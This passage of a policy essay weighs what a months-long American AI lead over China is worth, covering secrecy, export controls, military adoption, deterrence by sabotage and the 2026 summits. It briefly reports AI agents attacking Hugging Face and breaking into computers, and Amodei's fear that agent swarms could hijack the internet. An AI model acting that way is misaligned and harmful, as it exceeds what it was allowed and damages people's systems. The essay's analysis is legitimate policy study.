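Courts can punish engineers for taking files, but engineers who change laboratories still remember which experiments failed. This knowledge is most valuable in the first months after the move, and it stays useful for as long as laboratories train models in roughly the same way.

Few researchers seem to be taking what they know to China. Qian cites research that followed 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did six years later. Prominent exceptions include Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu. But Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of American salaries and have less compute for experiments, which makes recruiting harder.

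A widely shared secret can spread even when few people leave. If 13 of 100 people leave over six years, each has about a 2.3 percent chance of leaving in a given year. If 100 such people know a secret, the chance that at least one leaves within a year is about 90 percent. If only ten know it, the chance is about 21 percent. The chance of a leak is much smaller, because many of those who leave won't join a Chinese laboratory and they may keep what they know to themselves. Still, the risk rises with the number of people who know a secret, which is why security experts want to limit each one to a few people.

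Paying people well enough to stay helps protect secrets without slowing their work. It is probably the cheapest protection per secret kept, and American laboratories already do so for commercial reasons.

### Spies at Los Alamos

The atomic bomb project used most of the measures that RAND associates with its highest security level. The American army built a remote laboratory at Los Alamos, censored the mail and told most workers only what they needed to know. The Soviet Union still had several spies there. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom British security had cleared despite his communist past, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

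The Americans tested that bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949. The CIA had considered 1953 the most likely date. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet programme one or two years, so without it the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, and their first production reactor didn't start until June 1948.

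The main lesson for AI is that a lead can survive even when strict secrecy fails, if the rival lacks something it can't copy. In the 1940s that was uranium and plutonium, and today it is chips. A laboratory that steals a training method but doesn't have enough chips is in roughly the position of Soviet physicists who had Fuchs's description but no plutonium. This is a good argument for combining secrecy with chip controls.

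But the comparison makes AI secrecy look easier than it is. Stolen weights are a working product, whereas someone who stole a bomb design would still have to build the bomb. AI companies also have to let customers use their models, which the army never had to do with the bomb. And a single bomb design stayed valuable for years. The reasoning models of 2024 are better compared to the bombing of Hiroshima, which showed every government that such a weapon was possible. Within a week, the US government published a long account of the general methods, partly to define what scientists could discuss in public.

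### Encryption on export

The American encryption controls of the 1990s failed in a different way. Washington generally allowed companies to export software only with short keys, often 40 bits long. In 1997 a graduate student using about 250 computers broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Stronger software was already available abroad. Phil Zimmermann had released his PGP program in 1991, and copies soon spread over the internet. In 1995 MIT Press printed its source code as a book, because the government did not treat books as munitions.

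An open-weight release today resembles PGP, because users abroad can copy it faster than any agency can act. Published training methods resemble the printed book. The encryption controls also weakened security for years after they ended. In 2015, long after Washington had stopped requiring weak keys, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites fall back on them. Weaker "export" versions of AI models could similarly leave foreign hospitals and banks, including those of American allies, with poorer defences.

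The comparison with encryption is weaker for closed frontier models. Anyone with an ordinary computer could run PGP, while a frontier model needs expensive chips, and only a few companies have the weights. The aims also differ. Washington wanted to read foreigners' messages, so it tried to keep strong encryption from them more or less indefinitely, and a delay of a few years counted as failure. A country that only wants to stay ahead in AI could be satisfied with a delay of months, if it can delay each new generation.

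### What secrecy costs

The tightest security would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. In December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems, but each evaluator might leak something. A laboratory could admit a few government-vetted evaluators, but the public would then have to trust conclusions that other scientists couldn't test.

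Secrecy would also make agreements between governments harder to verify. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the training of new models, each would want proof that the other was complying. Satellites can find a data centre but can't show what its chips are computing, so inspectors would need some access to the machines or their records. The sealed networks and shielded rooms that protect against spies would make that access harder to provide.

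Restrictions on foreign staff could damage the lead most directly. Qian reports that researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States. Thiergart thinks government clearances are too slow for AI companies, which often employ foreigners in positions they couldn't otherwise fill. Excluding these people would slow American research and give some of them a reason to work in China. One precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California who lost his security clearance in 1950 over suspected communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and went on to lead its missile programme.

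Secrecy can also frighten the rival it is supposed to hold back. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed not to tell Stalin about the bomb, but he already knew from his spies, and their secrecy gave him another reason to distrust them. Beijing may similarly learn that an American laboratory has an unreleased model without learning what it can do, and prepare for the worst. But in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer risks when they can't see how close their rivals are. Secrecy is probably most dangerous when it is partial, and a rival knows about a model but can't judge how much of a threat it is.

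Supporters of secrecy reply, with good reason, that publishing a model gives it to every rival the same day and can't be undone. Theft takes time and may fail, and distillation copies only part of the model. If a lead is worth having, even imperfect secrecy protects it better than publication does.

This reply is convincing for weights and the most valuable training methods. It is a much weaker argument against publishing safety tests, accident reports or the approximate size of a training run, which outsiders need to judge the risks. Publishing these can still help a rival, because news that a new approach works may be enough to lead the rival to try it. Developers could wait a few months to publish details that reveal such an approach, and publish the rest without delay.

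How much to spend on protecting a secret should also depend on how long it will stay secret. A company can't justify taking years to build sealed facilities to protect one idea that competitors will rediscover in four months. It has a much better reason to build them for model weights, since the same facilities can hold each new model.

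## What a lead of months is worth

Chip controls and secrecy are expensive ways to protect a lead of about half a year, so they make sense only if that lead is useful. A government could use the time to defeat its rival, to bargain, or to slow down and make AI safer without falling behind. It can't use the same months for all three, because whatever lead it gives up for safety testing can't then help it win a war or a negotiation.

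### How fast an army can use a better model

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the boldest claim, writing in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence will give a "decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". In two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules for AI, and that democracies mostly need to avoid squandering their advantage in compute. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would turn into military domination.

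An analysis in The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of months mostly wouldn't give a country a military advantage, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. The article cites no study for this, but in it Aaron Estes, a former defence official, explains that most military AI programmes get stuck providing what a model needs: clean data, a secure place to run, clear rules about who may act on its advice, and connections to older systems not designed for it. An opinion article in the same publication adds that the Pentagon can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model.

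A long delay in putting a model into military service can cancel a lead of months. In an invented example, an American model comes out seven months before its Chinese equivalent, but the Pentagon takes 13 months to put its model into service while the Chinese military takes five. Chinese forces would then have their model a month before American forces had theirs. The Chinese military may be as slow as the American one, and the lead would then survive, but both would be using models that their countries' laboratories had long since replaced.

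AI is also harder to use in combat, because most military AI works only with a network connection, which an enemy would try to cut. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the military can't build them into weapons or the equipment that troops carry. In March 2026 the US Army announced Project ARIA, which aims to make AI work where communications fail, but it is still at an early stage.

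Some uses are faster. Intelligence officers and planners already work with AI, largely through software from companies such as Palantir, and once that software is in place, a newer model can probably replace an older one quickly. Cyberattack is faster still, because it needs only a few skilled teams. A lead of months could therefore matter a great deal at the start of a cyber campaign, but it is much less likely to produce a victory like the one in the Gulf War.

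A government also can't be sure how far ahead it is, so starting a war because its models seem seven months better would be risky. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models it hasn't released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

### A rival that attacks first

Even if a lead could become decisive, the rival might act to prevent that. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, argue that the rival would sabotage the leader's project. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

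Their reasoning starts from what China would expect if the United States were close to building superintelligence. If the United States kept control of the system, it might be able to disarm China. If it lost control, the system could endanger everyone, including China. Beijing would be better off in both cases if the project failed, so it would have a reason to make it fail. Washington would reason the same way about a Chinese project. If both governments understand this, neither should expect a sudden bid for dominance to work, so both have a reason not to try.

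The theory requires a rival to notice the danger in time and to be able to stop it. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the most important warning sign would be AI that does AI research by itself, with each generation quickly building the next. Spies, hackers and satellites would have to find the project before it got that far. The rival could then begin with quiet measures, such as having an insider spoil a training run, and go on to cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling. Its last resort would be to bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such attacks are easy enough that the standoff already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build large data centres far from cities. They also oppose a Manhattan Project for AI because it would invite sabotage.

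A short lead makes sabotage more effective. If the leader is seven months ahead and an attack sets it back a year, it ends up five months behind. But the former leader then has the same reason to attack the new one.

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that rivals may not see a breakthrough coming. Satellites can find data centres, but they may not be able to detect a better training method. Rivals may also have too little time to respond. If AI made research ten times faster, a project would make a year of progress in about five weeks, and a foreign government would have to detect this, believe it and act on it within that time. The change could also be too gradual to give a clear signal. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors across the industry, but it is hard to say when during such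 a process a rival should attack.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work with imperfect information and that the alternatives are worse. The laboratories' weak security makes this reply more convincing. If foreign intelligence services can probably steal a model, they can probably also learn that one is nearly finished. But the sealed buildings and strict secrecy that Aschenbrenner wants would make this much harder to learn. A rival without this information might attack too late or, worse, attack a project that was no threat.

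Critics, including Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in a 2025 RAND commentary, also doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, against research that has not yet harmed it, and risk war with a nuclear power. History suggests that governments hesitate to do this. In 1963 the Kennedy administration explored an attack on China's nuclear sites, when China could not have struck back at American cities. The Johnson administration decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, a month before the first Chinese nuclear test. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons.

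Defenders of the theory can reply that Stuxnet is the better guide, since a state can deny responsibility for a cyberattack and adjust how much damage it does. This makes cyber sabotage much more plausible than a missile strike, but it may also be less effective, because the victim can repair the damage, move the work to another data centre and improve its defences. MAIM is a good reason to doubt that rivals would let a country win with a short lead, but a weaker reason to think that sabotage would reliably stop the leader.

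### What the summits traded

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed chips each time. When Nvidia's Jensen Huang joined the American delegation to Beijing at the last minute in May, Washington had already approved large sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to Chinese companies. But Beijing didn't much want the chips and was restricting imports, so Washington could hardly use them to win concessions. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter.

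Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in May that the United States and China would write a protocol on AI best practices, meant to keep the most powerful models away from non-state actors. In September the two countries held their first AI dialogue in the United States, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led it with the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to formalize the dialogue and to open a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected the next meeting by November.

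The dialogue covers the risks and benefits of advanced AI. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that Bessent suggested discussing uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In November he added that the two sides would share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

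The incident channel was still mostly an outline when the leaders announced it. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reports that the White House gave no starting date and didn't say which incidents would count or what each side would disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell the other country. He thinks an agent that breaks into computers in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Because a runaway agent can look like a state attack, the channel would make the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe less likely to start by mistake.

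None of this depended on an American lead, since both countries would want warning of a runaway agent even if their models were equally good. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, even sees the size of the lead as an obstacle to cooperation. He said at a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. By his account, the modest results of September may be near the limit of what the two governments can agree on.

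Trump flew to Shenzhen for the third meeting on November 18, two days after the Commerce Department released its new limits on chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump at the airport, breaking with almost 50 years of practice. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who says Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". This is some evidence that chip controls give Washington leverage, though neither side announced a major concession.

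After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it. In the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the two countries had already agreed to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons decisions. The unwritten promise about "major" operations adds little to that agreement until the two countries define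 "major".

The two governments set their next AI dialogue for November 27, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead.

### Minerals against chips

Beijing has leverage of its own because American factories need Chinese minerals. After the September summit, the White House was still trying to end shortages of rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. China had also suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, and the wider trade truce has a deadline in January. The Straits Times reports that new Chinese controls on rare earths would wreck the truce, so Beijing has a reason to hold back. It can still threaten to impose them whenever Washington tightens the rules on chips.

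A country's leverage lasts until the other side can replace what it is missing. China would need about half a year to match a frontier model that Washington kept from it. It will probably need several years to replace the most advanced chipmaking tools, and new mines and refineries for critical minerals also take years to build. Chips and the tools to make them therefore give Washington much more leverage than models do, and minerals give Beijing serious leverage in return.

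Access to American models has hardly been part of the bargaining. Trump has said he doesn't want to share the American lead with China, so Beijing has had no offer to consider. Bessent described the lead to CNBC as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, not as something to trade. If Washington ever offered access, it would have to do so early, because Beijing would have less reason each month to make concessions for it.

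### What the June order taught allies

The United States has more leverage over its allies, because most of them have no frontier model of their own. It used some of that leverage in June 2026, apparently unintentionally, when the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. Five days later, Hendrix (2026) wrote in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that the order was raising alarm among foreign governments about relying on American AI. The order suggested that Washington might withdraw access case by case, without a settled rule.

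Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who helped organise an open letter against the order, told Hendrix that Mythos was probably the best model for finding software faults but not uniquely good. If he is right, foreign companies could get most of what they lost from another model. But they still learned that an American supplier might have to disconnect them within hours, even if they were based in an allied country.

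An Economist editorial, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China*, expects both Washington and Beijing to restrict their models for economic and strategic reasons. It notes that Trump has already used allies' military dependence as a bargaining tool. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, asks what would happen to a country if America cut off its access: "Are your factories going to still run?" The question is reasonable, even though Mensch sells an alternative to American models.

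The editorial doubts that national models are the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised well over $100 billion, and it argues that a state project spending much less would not be credible. It cites Quaero, a now little-remembered search engine that the French and German governments announced in 2005 as a rival to Google. It recommends that countries build data centres at home, so that they could run open-weight models if they lost access to the best closed ones.

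This would take years in many places. By the editorial's figures, connecting a new data centre to the grid takes about two years in America, three in Britain or India, and slightly longer in Germany or South Korea. Washington could therefore put pressure on these countries for much longer than it could on China, although it has far less reason to. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so an ally that prepares for an American cut-off may end up relying more on Chinese technology.

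American companies have started to use this argument against other controls. In September, industry groups whose members include Nvidia and OpenAI told Congress that a bill requiring location tracking on exported chips would reinforce the idea that buyers can't trust American products. These groups' members have sales to protect, but the June order made the claim easier to believe. On behalf of ASML, the Dutch government has also objected to the bill on chipmaking tools from allied countries.

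There is better evidence that the order worried people abroad than that it changed governments' plans. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects the rest of the world to sign up if the United States sets safety rules by itself. That could happen if the rules are predictable, but the June order offered no rules for allies to sign up to.

### How much slowing down a lead allows

Amodei (2026) wants to use the American lead to make AI development safer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons for slowing down: AI's growing role in building new AI, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that democratic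 governments then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

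Competition with China limits how much of that time the United States can take. In a passage of the essay quoted by Qian, Amodei writes that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed "will pull ahead". He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would extend it through tighter limits on chips and chipmaking tools and better protection against model theft and distillation.

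This limit is tight. If China is seven months behind, and the United States slows to a fraction *p* of its normal pace while China continues at a fraction *q* of the normal US pace, China catches up after 7/(*q* − *p*) months.

| American pace | China catches up if it doesn't slow | China catches up if it slows to three-quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Complete stop | 7 months | 9 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months |
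| Three-quarters | 28 months | Never |

If China doesn't slow at all, American laboratories can delay by a total of seven months before it catches up, however they spread the slowdown. That is less than the year or two that Amodei wants. If China slows to three-quarters of its pace and the United States slows to half of its own, American laboratories can delay by 14 months before they lose the lead.

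If American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too, even without an agreement, because they learn so much from American ones. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. It expects a limit on American laboratories' compute or on automated research to shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. The argument relies partly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation alone saves China about six and a half months, but the evidence for that figure is thin. Holding back releases gives testers more time with each model, but it doesn't slow research inside the laboratories, so it does little about AI that builds its own successors.

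Qian doubts that Washington would ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. On a visit there, several people told her that stricter export controls would give the United States a larger lead and make it more comfortable with slowing down. She asked how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Each time tests show China behind, people point to another Chinese advantage that might soon make up the difference.

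Qian argues that many of these advantages matter less than they seem to. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but its laboratories are short of the advanced chips they also need to train models. Chinese surveillance also provides less of an advantage in training data than some people fear, because laboratories in both countries do most of their early training on the same, largely Western, material. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1 percent of the web.

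Bessent's remarks after the Shenzhen summit illustrate her point. He told CNBC that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, but also that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against Chinese models. The long lead he saw in chips had not made him more willing to slow down.

Qian's evidence comes mostly from conversations and public debate, so it can't show that no lead would ever be enough. Fear of China also has some basis, because public tests can miss unreleased models, and a few months could matter much more than they do now if AI begins to speed up research sharply. But she has found a gap in Amodei's plan. A government that is always trying to extend its lead will always have a reason to put off using it to slow down. Congress could avoid this by deciding in advance how large a measured lead would trigger a slowdown and how long the slowdown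 would last.

Amodei has since moved somewhat towards binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still opposes a full pause and wants to keep the export controls. His company is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has to consider its investors, but a law would hold its competitors to the same limits.

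Safety work is the best-supported use of a lead of months. It doesn't require an army to adopt a model quickly or Beijing to give anything up, and even seven months is enough to find and fix some faults before release. But the government has to want to use its lead this way. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins".
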